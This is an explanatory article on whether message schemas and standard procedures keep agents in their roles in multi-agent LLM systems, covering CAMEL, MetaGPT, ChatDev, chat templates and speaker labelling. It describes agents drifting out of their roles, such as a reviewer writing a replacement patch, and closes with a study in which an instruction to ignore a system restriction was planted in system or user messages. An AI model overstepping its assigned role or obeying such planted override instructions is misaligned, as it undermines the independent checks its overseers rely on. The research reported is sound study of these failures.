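# Structured messages and standard operating procedures in multi-agent LLM systems: do they keep agents in their roles?

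## What are message schemas and standard operating procedures, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several large language models (LLMs), or several copies of one model, work on a single task by sending each other messages. Most such systems give each participant a job, such as planning, writing code or checking that code. A *message schema* is a machine-checkable description of these messages. It lists the fields a message must have, the type of value in each field and, for some fields, the allowed values. A *standard operating procedure* (SOP) is a fixed order of steps that specifies when each participant acts, what input it works from and what it must deliver. Designers took schemas from software engineering and procedures from human organisations. They use both to make the models' output predictable and in the hope that each participant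 will stick to its own job.

### Agents, roles and the reasons for splitting work

In this literature, "agent" mostly means a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and message history and, usually, some tools, such as a command that reads a file or runs a test. The programmer Simon Willison has praised a short version of this definition from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

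The loop itself is ordinary code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. It builds the prompt, passes it to the model, reads the answer, calls any tool specified in the answer, and then repeats. The distinction between model and harness matters because the harness always does what its programmer wrote, while the model does what its training and prompt make likely.

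An agent's role defines the work it should do and the work it should leave to others. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, treat a role as a contract with clauses of both kinds. For example, a planner must break the problem down and must not state a final answer. On their account, the prohibitions make a set of roles a division of labour. Without them, three agents could each solve the whole problem without breaking their contracts.

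Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, gives three reasons to split work among several agents. First, a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant material builds up in its context, the text it has before it when it answers. A customer-support agent therefore does better if a second agent reads 2,000 tokens of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, often a word or part of one.) Second, separate agents can search in parallel. Third, an agent with a few well-chosen tools picks the right one more often than an agent with twenty or more.

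Lecture slides from UT Austin add independent judgment as a reason that bears more directly on roles. A reviewer that did not choose the implementation can criticise it without contradicting its own work, but this benefit lasts only while it stays in the reviewer role.

Such teams may not be worth using. In its guide, Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and warns in particular against dividing software work by job title. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic also notes, in an account of its own research system, that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. Yet much of the work on roles and procedures has used simulated software teams, of which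 MetaGPT and ChatDev are the best-known examples.

### Role flipping in CAMEL

An agent may fail to keep to its role, a problem that Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) call *role drift* in *ATC*. Their examples include a verifier that starts planning, a retriever that draws conclusions its evidence does not support, and an executor that changes something nobody approved. The message in each case can look sensible on its own. In the broad sense, the term covers any case in which an agent takes on the work, viewpoint or voice of another role, including "echoing", which researchers have since measured separately.

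The problem appeared early, in *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether two chat models could finish a task together with almost no human help. A person supplies a rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A helper agent turns the idea into a specific task, in this case building a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on their sentiment. The two agents then work without the person. The trader (the "AI user") gives instructions one at a time, and the programmer (the "AI assistant") answers each with a solution. Both were copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old.

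The loop is simple enough to write down. Let Mₜ be the record of all instructions and solutions up to step t, U the user agent and A the assistant agent. Then

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)  and  Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁),

where I is the new instruction and S the new solution. The harness adds the pair to the record, and the next step begins. Each agent therefore works from a text that the other agent half wrote. If one of them steps out of its role, that message enters the record too, and both agents read it at every later step.

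Humans steer the agents only before the first message, through what Li and colleagues call *inception prompts*: one for the helper that specifies the task, one for the assistant and one for the user. After that, the two agents prompt each other. The assistant's and user's prompts mirror each other, each naming both roles, stating the task and setting out a format. The user must write an instruction, with an optional input, and nothing else. The assistant must begin its reply with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." When the user judges the task complete, it must reply with a single agreed word.

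In some conversations, the assistant began to instruct the user, and the user obeyed. Li and colleagues called this *role flipping*. They also saw three other failures. The assistant sometimes repeated the user's instruction back, or promised to act ("I will...") without doing anything, and some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. To prevent role flipping, they added the rules "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" to the assistant's prompt. They also concluded that the assistant should not ask questions, since questions can lead to role flipping, and they included this rule in their prompts for programming tasks.

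Li and colleagues give examples of role flipping but no rate, so their paper doesn't show how well the prompt's rules prevented it. Two details suggest the rules were not enough. Role flipping was among the problems they found when they analysed the conversations they had generated, which number 25,000 in the general-purpose set alone. They also made the harness end the conversation if the assistant instructs the user, which would probably have been unnecessary if the prompt had already solved the problem.

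The pair could still produce results that people liked. In 453 human judgments over 100 tasks, the CAMEL solution won 76.3% of the time and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo won 10.4%. The comparison somewhat favors CAMEL, because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into the final solution. People judged only the quality of the answers, so the votes don't show which agent did which part of the work.

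### Five kinds of structure

CAMEL's rules against flipping roles are instructions in a prompt, which make some replies more likely than others but don't guarantee compliance. Yang and colleagues compare such prompts with older research on multi-agent systems, in which roles and norms existed outside the agents and the system either made violations impossible or punished them. A role prompt for a language model does neither, and they describe its prose clauses as having "nothing to make them bind".

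People who build these systems use "structure" for several devices that differ on this point. The differences are easier to see with an invented team, in which a *planner*, an *engineer* and a *reviewer* have to add a rate limit to a login page. The limit caps how often one network address can try a password within a certain time, which slows down anyone guessing passwords. The planner breaks the job into steps, the engineer writes the code, and the reviewer looks for defects but leaves the engineer to fix them.

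*Role tokens* work at the lowest level. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to flatten a conversation into one long sequence before the model can read it. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used model library, each chat model comes with a template for this step, often with special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and whose it is. The common roles are user, assistant and system (for standing instructions). Software places the tokens reliably, but the model learns how to respond to them from many training examples in which a certain kind of text follows a certain token. This training gives the tokens a strong influence on the model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The common set also has no token for "planner" or "reviewer", so designers have to convey those roles in some other way.

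Messages usually identify the agent they come from with a label called a *speaker field*. The label is a dependable record of origin if the harness fills it in, but if the model writes it, the label may be wrong, and software can at most check that the name is on the list. Either way, a label such as "reviewer" reminds the model of its role but doesn't restrict what it writes next. Maliha and colleagues make the same complaint about role fields in general, which they say declare a role without keeping an agent's output within it.

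Real enforcement begins with *typed payloads*, message contents that must conform to a schema. The schema is usually written for JSON, a plain-text format for records made up of named fields. For years developers simply asked models for JSON. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a note on that company's release of a stricter feature, recalls that the earlier modes usually returned what he wanted but never guaranteed it. The stricter method is *constrained decoding*, in which software rules out, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. According to *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's documentation of the feature, the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list, unless it refuses on safety grounds or hits the length limit before completing its answer. Software therefore enforces the form of the message, but many schemas also contain a *free-text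 field*, which accepts any string of characters.

*Procedures* can be requests or constraints. A sentence in the engineer's prompt such as "wait for the plan before you write code" is a request. A harness enforces the order if it doesn't call the engineer until a plan exists, or if it controls each *handoff*, the transfer of work or control from one agent to another. CAMEL's harness enforces a small procedure by making the two agents take turns. Turn-taking did not prevent flipping, because the assistant could still give orders on its turn. Maliha and colleagues say that in larger systems, too, an agent can produce a message that violates its role inside an otherwise valid workflow.

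*Write permissions* govern which files, or which parts of the team's shared data, a role may change. In a code example from Anthropic, the coding agent has tools to read files, write files and list directories. The verification agent can read files, run tests and execute code, but it has no tool for writing files. Software enforces this limit, so changing the prompt cannot give the agent that tool. However, a program the agent executes might still change a file unless something else prevents it. Write permissions also don't restrict what an agent writes in its messages.

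### Two valid messages

Suppose the engineer has submitted a first version of the rate limit and the harness calls the reviewer. The schema for a review has four fields. "Sender" must be one of the three role names, "type" must be "plan", "patch" or "review", and "verdict" must be "approve" or "changes_requested". The fourth field, "comments", holds a string. The reviewer might return this:

```json
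{
  "sender": "reviewer",
  "type": "review",
  "verdict": "changes_requested",
  "comments": "The counter of login attempts never resets, so a user who mistypes a password five times can never log in again. No test covers this case."
}
```

It might equally return this, where each "\n" stands for a line break:

```json
{
  "sender": "reviewer",
  "type": "review",
  "verdict": "changes_requested",
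  "comments": "Replace limit.py with this version:\n\nimport time\nfrom collections import defaultdict\n\nattempts = defaultdict(list)\n\ndef allow(address):\n    now = time.time()\n    recent = [t for t in attempts[address] if now - t < 900]\n    attempts[address] = recent + [now]\n    return len(recent) < 5"
}
```

The second message contains a complete replacement patch. The reviewer has done the engineer's job without breaking any of the system's usual rules. The sender is correct, the verdict is a permitted value, the message came at the right step, and the reviewer has not edited any files. If the engineer copies the code, the team will ship a patch that no independent reviewer has examined, even though the log will record that the engineer wrote it and the reviewer reviewed it.

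Human reviewers regularly suggest code, and a one-line suggestion is often the quickest way to explain a defect, so such a message is not always a failure. The second message counts as drift because this reviewer's contract leaves repairs to the engineer. A schema validator can't make that distinction because it receives a string in both cases.

One hypothesis is that structure prevents role drift. Narrow fields, a fixed order of work and restricted tools give an agent fewer chances to do another agent's job, and perhaps the format also helps the agent stay focused on its own. If so, out-of-role work should become rarer as designers tighten the structure, even in the text of comments. The other hypothesis is that structure removes only the drift that format checks can detect. Malformed messages and out-of-turn actions would then disappear, but agents would still put patches in review comments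 or plans in test reports at much the same rate.

Both could be partly true, for different parts of a job. Yang and colleagues gave a planner a schema with no field for a final answer. This stopped the planner from submitting one, but did not always stop it from solving the problem.

The usual measurements do not distinguish the hypotheses well. Schema validity is the same for both of the reviewer's messages. The quality of the finished product is not much more informative, since the login page may work well with the reviewer's code. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) makes the general point that two systems can reach identical accuracy on their final output while their parts follow their roles to very different degrees. A test of either hypothesis has to compare what the agents wrote inside their valid messages with what their roles allowed.

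## How do MetaGPT and ChatDev run a software team by procedure?

MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate a small software company. A user enters a short request, and several agents with job titles follow a fixed sequence of steps to produce a program. In MetaGPT, each agent writes a document that the next one works from, while in ChatDev, the agents work in pairs and discuss each step.

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) chose documents over conversation between models, which they distrusted. They compare such conversation to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line of players, and they make fun of agents who greet each other and ask about lunch. They argue that human teams avoid much of this by following standard procedures.

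### One request through MetaGPT

MetaGPT's worked example starts with a request for a Python program for drawing pictures. Five agents work on it in turn. Each agent's prompt gives its name, job profile, goal and constraints, and some agents also have tools suited to their jobs. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

The *product manager* first writes a product requirements document with the product's goals, "user stories" ("As a user, I want..."), a survey of competing products and a pool of requirements. The *architect* turns this into a system design, with a list of files, the data structures and interfaces (what each part of the program accepts and returns) and a diagram of which part calls which. The *project manager* uses the design to make a task list, with one task per code file, and assigns the tasks to engineers. The *engineer* writes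 the files. The *quality assurance (QA) engineer* writes unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code, and looks for bugs to fix.

Hong and colleagues print several of these documents in an appendix, though they seem to have mixed up two projects. The request is for a drawing program, but the requirements and the design are for a colour meter that displays the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse. Each document has fixed headings, with prose or a list of strings under each. The design gives the names of its four files as a Python list. It also has a heading for anything unclear, where the architect wrote that the requirement was clear.

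Headings and lists make a document easy for a program to parse, but they do little to control what goes under them. Hong and colleagues claim that their documents prevent irrelevant or missing content, yet the product manager's chart of competitors for the drawing program is titled "Reach and engagement of campaigns". The QA engineer's test file opens with a comment that suggests moving the class under test to its own file, perhaps named color_picker.py. The architect decides where code goes, and the architect's list already contained that file. The comment is trivial, and a human tester might well leave the same one, but it puts advice that belongs to the architect's role in the QA engineer's well-formed file.

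### The message pool

Agents in MetaGPT normally publish documents to a shared *message pool* rather than sending them to particular agents. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the product manager's requirements and can ignore most of what the QA engineer writes. Hong and colleagues introduced subscriptions to spare agents irrelevant reading. Subscriptions don't restrict access, since any agent can still fetch what it needs from the pool.

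The mechanism takes only a few lines of code. In an example from *Agent Communication*, a documentation page by DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, a role calls `_watch` with the type of action whose results it should receive. The Chinese version of the page also shows the sending side, where the program wraps the agent's text in a message object and sets the `cause_by` field to the action that produced the text. A developer's notes on the source code, *MetaGPT day06 Environment组件源码 多智能体辩论*, quote the test for incoming messages. A role keeps a new message if it watches the action named in `cause_by` or if the message lists the role as a recipient. The role does nothing until a message passes this test.

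Hong and colleagues describe a stricter condition, in which an agent acts only after it has received everything its step depends on. A language model will usually produce a system design when asked for one, even if the requirements don't exist yet. An architect that started early would have to guess them, and the agents after it would build on the guess. MetaGPT's harness prevents this by enforcing the order.

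The `cause_by` field is also dependable, but it records only which action produced a text, and the text itself is a string. If the architect wrote the finished program under "Implementation approach", the pool would still deliver it as a design to every role that subscribes to designs.

### Tests and retries

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code without running it and missed some errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added a testing loop. The engineer agent writes code from the requirements and the design, then writes and runs unit tests for it. If a test fails, the engineer looks through earlier messages in its memory, compares the code with the requirements and the design, corrects the code and tries again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries, so the code may still contain errors when the engineer stops.

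The loop also blurs the boundary between two roles. The engineer now writes and runs tests, which is the QA engineer's job, and the QA engineer is supposed to fix bugs as well as find them. Either could do much of the other's work without breaking a rule, so role drift between them would be hard to define.

Hong and colleagues describe an extension in an appendix that makes roles even less fixed. Before each new project, every agent reviews feedback from earlier projects and revises the constraints in its own prompt. The message formats do not change, so agents can rewrite only the parts of their roles that exist solely as prose. This could sharpen the roles or erode them, but Hong and colleagues report no measurements of either effect.

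### ChatDev's chat chain

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the order of work but lets the agents talk to each other. Its *chat chain* divides a project into three phases (design, coding and testing) and five subtasks: design, code writing, code completion, code review, and a system test in which the agents run the program. The agents play a CEO, a CTO, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, but only two take part in any one subtask, one as the *instructor* and the other as the *assistant*. In a code review, for example, the reviewer points out a defect and the programmer changes the code.

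The two agents talk until they agree, and the assistant then marks its reply as the solution. The harness also ends a subtask after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Within a phase, both agents work from the record of their conversation. The next phase receives only the solutions from earlier phases, which keeps the text short and leaves out most of the discussion.

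ChatDev uses pairs of agents like CAMEL's and adds a project plan. Qian and colleagues reuse CAMEL's inception prompts and list role flipping among the problems the prompts are meant to prevent, but they don't report how often it happened.

On one point they reversed CAMEL's rules, which discouraged questions from the assistant. Qian and colleagues encourage the assistant to ask for missing details before it answers, because they had noticed that vague instructions lead to incomplete or broken code. A programmer might need the exact name of an external library and of the class to use from it. In their notation, with I for the instructor, A for the assistant, → for an instruction and ⇝ for a response, the ordinary pattern is

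⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩, repeated,

and the new one is

⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩ repeated, A ⇝ I⟩, repeated.

In the inner loop, the assistant gives the instructions and the instructor responds. Qian and colleagues call this a deliberate "role reversal" and the whole technique *communicative dehallucination*, which they use in code completion, review and testing. An assistant that directs its instructor would be misbehaving in CAMEL, but here it is following the procedure. So to decide whether an agent has drifted, we need to know what the procedure permits at that step as well as what the message says.

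### Documents and dialogue

MetaGPT and ChatDev work in similar ways. In both, the harness decides who acts next. ChatDev also passes on a finished product at the end of each phase, and MetaGPT's documents consist largely of ordinary sentences. ChatDev differs by adding a conversation inside each step.

Conversation lets a ChatDev programmer ask about an ambiguous requirement and get an answer. In MetaGPT, the architect can note the ambiguity in the design, but Hong and colleagues describe no step at which the product manager would reply. ChatDev's approach also requires more free-form turns, each of which gives an agent another opportunity to take over its partner's work. MetaGPT's single document per role offers fewer such opportunities, although a long document can still contain plenty of out-of-role material. Neither paper measures which arrangement keeps agents closer to their roles.

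### MetaGPT's scores on programming exercises

MetaGPT's best-known results come from two sets of short programming exercises. Using GPT-4, it solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues reported both scores as the best to date. These scores are now of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and such short exercises don't test teamwork much.

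Even at the time, it was unclear how much the team contributed. Hong and colleagues compare MetaGPT's HumanEval score with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves, five times in each of three settings, it averaged 72.4% with only the problem as its prompt, 80.0% with an added instruction to reply only in code, and 81.2% when a small program extracted the code from the reply.

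The engineer's test loop accounts for another 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score. Subtracting them leaves about 81.7%, roughly what a single GPT-4 scores when its replies are parsed properly. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 versions may have differed, but it suggests that the roles and documents added very little on these exercises and that running the tests helped.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

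To test larger programs, Hong and colleagues built SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks, and used seven of them to compare frameworks. Five are well-known games, such as Snake and 2048, and the other two are a viewer for Excel files and a small customer database. People graded each program's "executability" from 1 (it fails) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed, each of up to three lines of code.

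MetaGPT performed much better than ChatDev in one comparison, but ChatDev performed much better when Qian and colleagues then tested the two frameworks on their own collection of 1,200 software descriptions.

| Measure | Reported by | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability, graded 1 to 4 | Hong and colleagues | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Human revisions | Hong and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | Hong and colleagues | 77.5 | 251.4 |
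| Tokens used | Hong and colleagues | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| Programs that compile and run | Qian and colleagues | 88.0% | 41.5% |
| Programs without placeholder code | Qian and colleagues | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Tokens used | Qian and colleagues | 22,949 | 29,279 |
| Wins in pairwise human judgments | Qian and colleagues | 88.0% | 7.9% |

The choice of model probably explains part of this. Qian and colleagues ran every framework on ChatGPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues mostly ran MetaGPT on GPT-4, and they don't state which model they used for ChatDev. In a separate test on five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Changing the model alone can therefore shift the score by a full point on a four-point scale, compared with the 1.5-point gap between the frameworks.

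The choice of tasks matters too. Without the test loop, MetaGPT scored 3.67 on the seven tasks used to compare it with ChatDev, but averaged 3.36 over all 70 tasks. A task-by-task table in the paper by Hong and colleagues gives 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev on the same seven tasks. These scores don't quite match the main figures, and Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-4 favored ChatDev less strongly than the human judges did. Comparing the same pairs of programs, it preferred ChatDev's in 57.1% of cases and MetaGPT's in 37.5%.

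Even with the same model and tasks, MetaGPT and ChatDev would differ in several ways at once. MetaGPT uses documents instead of dialogue, but it also has different roles, different prompts and a loop that runs tests. Only the loop's effect can be separated from the others. MetaGPT's programs needed 2.25 human revisions without the loop and 0.83 with it, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev, so almost all of MetaGPT's advantage in revisions came from running the code. MetaGPT kept most of its advantage in executability without the loop, and any of the remaining differences could explain that.

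All these measures concern the quality of the software and what it cost to produce, so none would change if the reviewer had written half the program. Some apparent drift might even count in a team's favour. Qian and colleagues noticed that their agents often proposed features nobody had asked for, such as a graphical interface or a harder level in a game. They regard this as a possible benefit of having several agents, and it may be, but a programmer that adds features during a code review is also reopening decisions from the design phase.

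### Removing the roles

Both groups also tested their systems with roles missing. Hong and colleagues removed agents from MetaGPT and averaged the results over two tasks. An engineer alone produced code with an executability of 1.0 that needed 10 revisions. Adding a product manager raised executability to 2.0 and reduced revisions to 6.5. With all four roles (engineer, product manager, architect and project manager), executability reached 4.0 with 2.5 revisions, and the cost was $1.39, compared with $0.92 for the engineer alone. The test did not include the QA engineer.

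The trend is plausible, although it comes from only two tasks. However, removing an agent from MetaGPT also removes the document it writes. The lone engineer had to write a whole program from a short request, without requirements, a design or a task list. The results may show only that a model writes better code when it has a plan. To show that separate roles matter, the experiment would have needed another condition in which one agent writes all the documents in turn and then the code.

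Qian and colleagues ran a cleaner test by deleting only the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts and keeping its agents and chat chain. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Their overall quality score, which multiplies the share of complete programs, the share that run and a measure of how closely the code matches the request, fell from 0.395 to 0.221. That was lower than in any of their other variants, including one that stopped as soon as the programmer had written a first version (0.251). Since the order of steps and the turn-taking stayed the same, the drop must come from the missing role descriptions.

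Role descriptions therefore influence what a model writes, even inside a fixed procedure. But ChatDev's descriptions included specific instructions as well as job titles. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote plain command-line programs. One reviewer's role called for careful bug detection, and without it the comments were too general to help the programmer much. Putting the same instructions in the task description, without any roles, might have produced much of the same benefit.

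The other variants give some idea of what the procedure itself contributed. When Qian and colleagues stopped the chain after code completion, quality was 0.369. Review raised it only to 0.372, and the system test to 0.395. Together, these two steps increased the share of runnable programs from 74% to 88%, but reduced the share without placeholder code from 62.5% to 56%. Removing the assistant's questions lowered quality to 0.309, a larger drop than from removing both steps, so the permitted role reversal appears to have helped.

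Qian and colleagues could have used their logs to look for role drift directly. They sorted the reviewer's comments by type of defect and found that 34.85% of code review discussions concerned methods that the programmer had not implemented. But they did not record whether the reviewer described the missing method or wrote it, which is how the two review messages in the login example differ. Neither the MetaGPT paper nor the ChatDev paper has any figures on this.

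### What became of the two frameworks

The two projects became public on the same day, 30 June 2023, and both have since moved away from the simulated company with one fixed procedure. According to MetaGPT's package page, the team presented AFlow, a method for generating agent workflows automatically, at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. It also launched a commercial product, MGX, in February of that year. The company's current site, Atoms, presents MGX as the step between MetaGPT and a service now named Atoms.

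On Product Hunt's *MGX (now Atoms)* page, the makers still say that the product is based on real software SOPs, but the agents' roles have changed. The list now includes a team leader and a data analyst alongside the product manager, architect and engineer, and it no longer includes a project manager or a QA engineer. The company told KrASIA (*From MetaGPT to Atoms*) that MGX gained about 500,000 registered users within a month.

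The open-source framework has received less attention. beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from a service that tracks code repositories, listed the last change as 21 January 2026. In May it rated the project "dying", despite the project's 68,000 stars on GitHub. The label comes from an automatic score, but four months without a change is a long time for a framework in this field.

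ChatDev is more actively maintained than MetaGPT and has changed more. OpenBMB's project repository, *ChatDev 2.0*, describes work from May 2025 that replaced the chat chain's fixed order with a central "puppeteer", trained by reinforcement learning, which decides as the task unfolds which agent acts next. Version 2.0, released on 7 January 2026, is a general platform on which users build their own teams and workflows without writing code. The original software company is now one template among many, stored in ChatDev_v1.yaml. OpenBMB also provides a command that checks these workflow files for syntax and schema errors, but it does not check the messages that agents write when the workflow runs.

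## What does a model see when another agent speaks to it?

MetaGPT's harness records which action produced each message, and ChatDev's controls which of two agents speaks next. But the model that has to reply gets only a sequence of tokens, so any clues to who is speaking have to be in that text. Developers designed the chat format for a conversation between one person and one assistant, so a harness has to fit a whole team's messages into a format with no separate role for other agents.

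### From a list of messages to one sequence

The chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content. According to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, a typical template prints each message's role between special marks, followed by the content and a token that ends the message. If the model is supposed to answer, the template ends by printing the marker that opens an assistant message.

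The marks vary between models. Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models made from the same base model. Mistral's template puts each user message between a pair of instruction marks, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks. So the marks affect what a model writes, but this doesn't show that the model uses them to work out who is speaking.

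The marker at the end matters most for getting the model to reply in its own role. If the template leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Templates commonly have a *tool* role for the results of tool calls, in addition to the system, user and assistant roles. A tool message can also have a name, but in an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the name identifies the function that produced the result ("multiply"), not a participant.

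When the reviewer from the login example sends the engineer a comment, the harness has to put it in one of the four slots. It usually goes in the user slot, or in the tool slot if the harness presents the reviewer as a tool the engineer can call. The other two slots don't fit because the comment isn't a standing instruction and the engineer didn't write it.

The choice of slot matters because models are trained to treat user messages as requests and tool results as information. A reviewer's comment in the user slot therefore looks to the engineer agent like a request from the person it works for. If the comment includes a replacement patch, the engineer has even more reason to paste it in.

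### One exchange in two prompts

Suppose the planner, the engineer and the reviewer have each sent one message about the rate limit. Each agent's prompt opens with a system message about its own role. The same three messages follow, but with different labels:

| Message | Label in the engineer's prompt | Label in the reviewer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The plan: five attempts per address in 15 minutes | user | user |
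| The engineer's report that limit.py now counts attempts | assistant | user |
| The reviewer's complaint that the counter never resets | user | assistant |

The engineer's prompt looks like an ordinary chat with a request, an answer and an objection. The planner and the reviewer are both labeled as the user, so the role tokens don't show that they are two agents. If the reviewer overstepped its role and changed the plan, the prompt would look as if the user had changed their mind.

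In the reviewer's prompt, the plan and the code seem to come from the same user. The reviewer's own complaint comes last, which causes trouble if the harness calls the reviewer again, perhaps to ask for a verdict. Because most models don't support two assistant messages in a row, Hugging Face's text-generation software treats a final assistant message as unfinished, removes the token that ends it and lets the model continue it.

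Developers use this deliberately, for example by writing the first few characters of a JSON reply and letting the model complete it. But it becomes a hazard when another agent's text ends up in the assistant slot. This can happen easily, because every agent's reply comes back from its model as an assistant message. A carelessly written harness might add these replies to a shared list and pass the list on unchanged.

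Suppose this happens just after the engineer has reported on limit.py. The reviewer's prompt now ends with the engineer's report, labelled as the reviewer's own unfinished message. The most natural continuation is more of the report, perhaps with more code. The model would then write as the engineer even though its system message calls it the reviewer.

If the harness adds a new user message after the report, the model will start a fresh reply, but its history will still present limit.py as its own work. The reviewer was supposed to be useful because it had no part in the implementation, and its prompt no longer reflects that.

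Each agent therefore needs its own version of the history, which the harness has to relabel at every turn. In *NET*, the developer ltwlf describes how Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to the company's AutoGen, does this in a group chat. It changes the role label on the other participants' messages from "assistant" to "user" and later changes it back.

### Names in fields and names in text

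Relabelling separates an agent's own messages from everyone else's, but it doesn't distinguish the other speakers from each other. Frameworks can put a speaker's name in a separate field beside the role and content, or in the message itself.

The field works only if the model's provider accepts it. According to Microsoft's *Transform Messages for Non-OpenAI Models*, a page from AutoGen's older documentation, the framework included the name in messages to OpenAI's models and left it out for others. Those other models received the name only if it appeared in the text.

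AutoGen's newer client code also attaches the name to user messages by default. Microsoft advises developers to switch this off for providers that don't support the name field, such as Groq, a company that hosts models. A second setting puts the speaker's name at the start of the content, as in "Reviewer said:", but it is off by default. If a developer turns off the field without turning on the prefix, the model receives the other agents' messages as user messages with no names attached.

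Mistral's service once rejected messages that included an agent's name. marklysze, a collaborator on AutoGen, reported that group chats failed with the error "Extra inputs are not permitted" and worked once the name was removed. An error like this is easier to notice than a name that is silently dropped. The report is old, and Mistral may have changed its service since.

When a provider accepts the name field, the model sees the name only if the provider's template prints it in the token sequence. A template that prints only the role and the content drops the name without warning. Developers can check this for open models, whose templates they can read. For a closed model, AutoGen's code shows only what the framework sends to the provider.

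A name is less necessary on an agent's own past messages, since the assistant label already identifies them. In April 2025, Microsoft removed the `name` field from assistant messages to OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2025).

The older AutoGen page demonstrates what happens without names. Two agents, Cathy and Joe, play a comedy duo, and both run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Each agent's system message gives its own name but not its partner's. Joe says that people find his name funny and asks for a joke about it. Cathy replies that she would need to know his name first.

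Joe then loses track of the request. He apologises, agrees that Cathy couldn't know his name, and tells a joke about *her* name instead. The harness had failed to give Cathy his name, but he mentions it in the free text of his reply, and she uses it from then on.

In a second run, the harness adds "'Joe' said:" or "'Cathy' said:" to the start of each message. Cathy now greets Joe by name in her first reply, but she begins her second reply with "'Cathy' said:". The harness had labelled her first reply too, so her history contained an assistant message that started this way, and the model continued the pattern.

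The copied label was correct here, but the model could have written another agent's name. Once models write labels themselves, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a label came from the harness. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, offers the same kind of label with a `deduplicate` setting that is on by default, presumably to stop labels from piling up. These are two short tutorial runs, so they show only that such things can happen.

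The harness can also use agents' names. Microsoft says that in Agent Framework's group chat, the orchestrator, which chooses who speaks next, sends each reply to all the other agents so that they have the full conversation. Messages carry an author name, and developers can write rules that depend on it. In one of Microsoft's examples, the chat ends when the last message comes from the designated approver and contains the word "approve". This rule would also end the chat if the approver wrote "I can't approve this yet".

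Such rules fail if the author name is wrong, which can happen even when the harness writes it. ltwlf reports that this happened intermittently. After the framework relabelled the messages, some had the wrong agent's name, such as "facilitator", or no name at all, and messages then went to the wrong agents. The streamed output still showed the correct names, which made the fault hard to trace. ltwlf suspected a timing problem and was preparing a fix.

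### What fine-tuned models learn about roles

Correct labels help only if the model uses them. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples) teaches a model to tell system messages from user messages or only to recognise typical content.

In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with a published method for making models give system messages priority. The system message in each test told the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore this restriction, either in the system message, whose author is allowed to change the rules, or in the user message, whose author is not.

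A model that distinguished system messages from user messages should have refused much less often when the sentence was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time when it was there and 99.8% when it was in the user message. The original GPT-3.5 distinguished the two more, refusing 74% and 100% of the time, respectively. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

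The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the findings were then checked on Gemma-2-9b-it. Both are small models from 2024. The training set had about 2,300 examples, built from 50 system instructions. The user's text in each example could be read either as material for the system's task or as a separate request. In one example, the system message is an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", because the model's task is to classify the question rather than answer it.

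The fine-tuned Llama did much better than the original on tests in which the user's text was meant to draw it away from its task. But when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions in either message. Adding swapped examples to the training set raised scores on four test sets from 33–90% to 72–96%.

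The improved model relied on another shortcut, closeness to the start of the text. In one test, it succeeded every time when the task instruction came first in the system message. Adding a few general sentences before the instruction, beginning with "You are an AI assistant", reduced its success rate to below 50%. Adding the same sentences after the instruction did much less harm.

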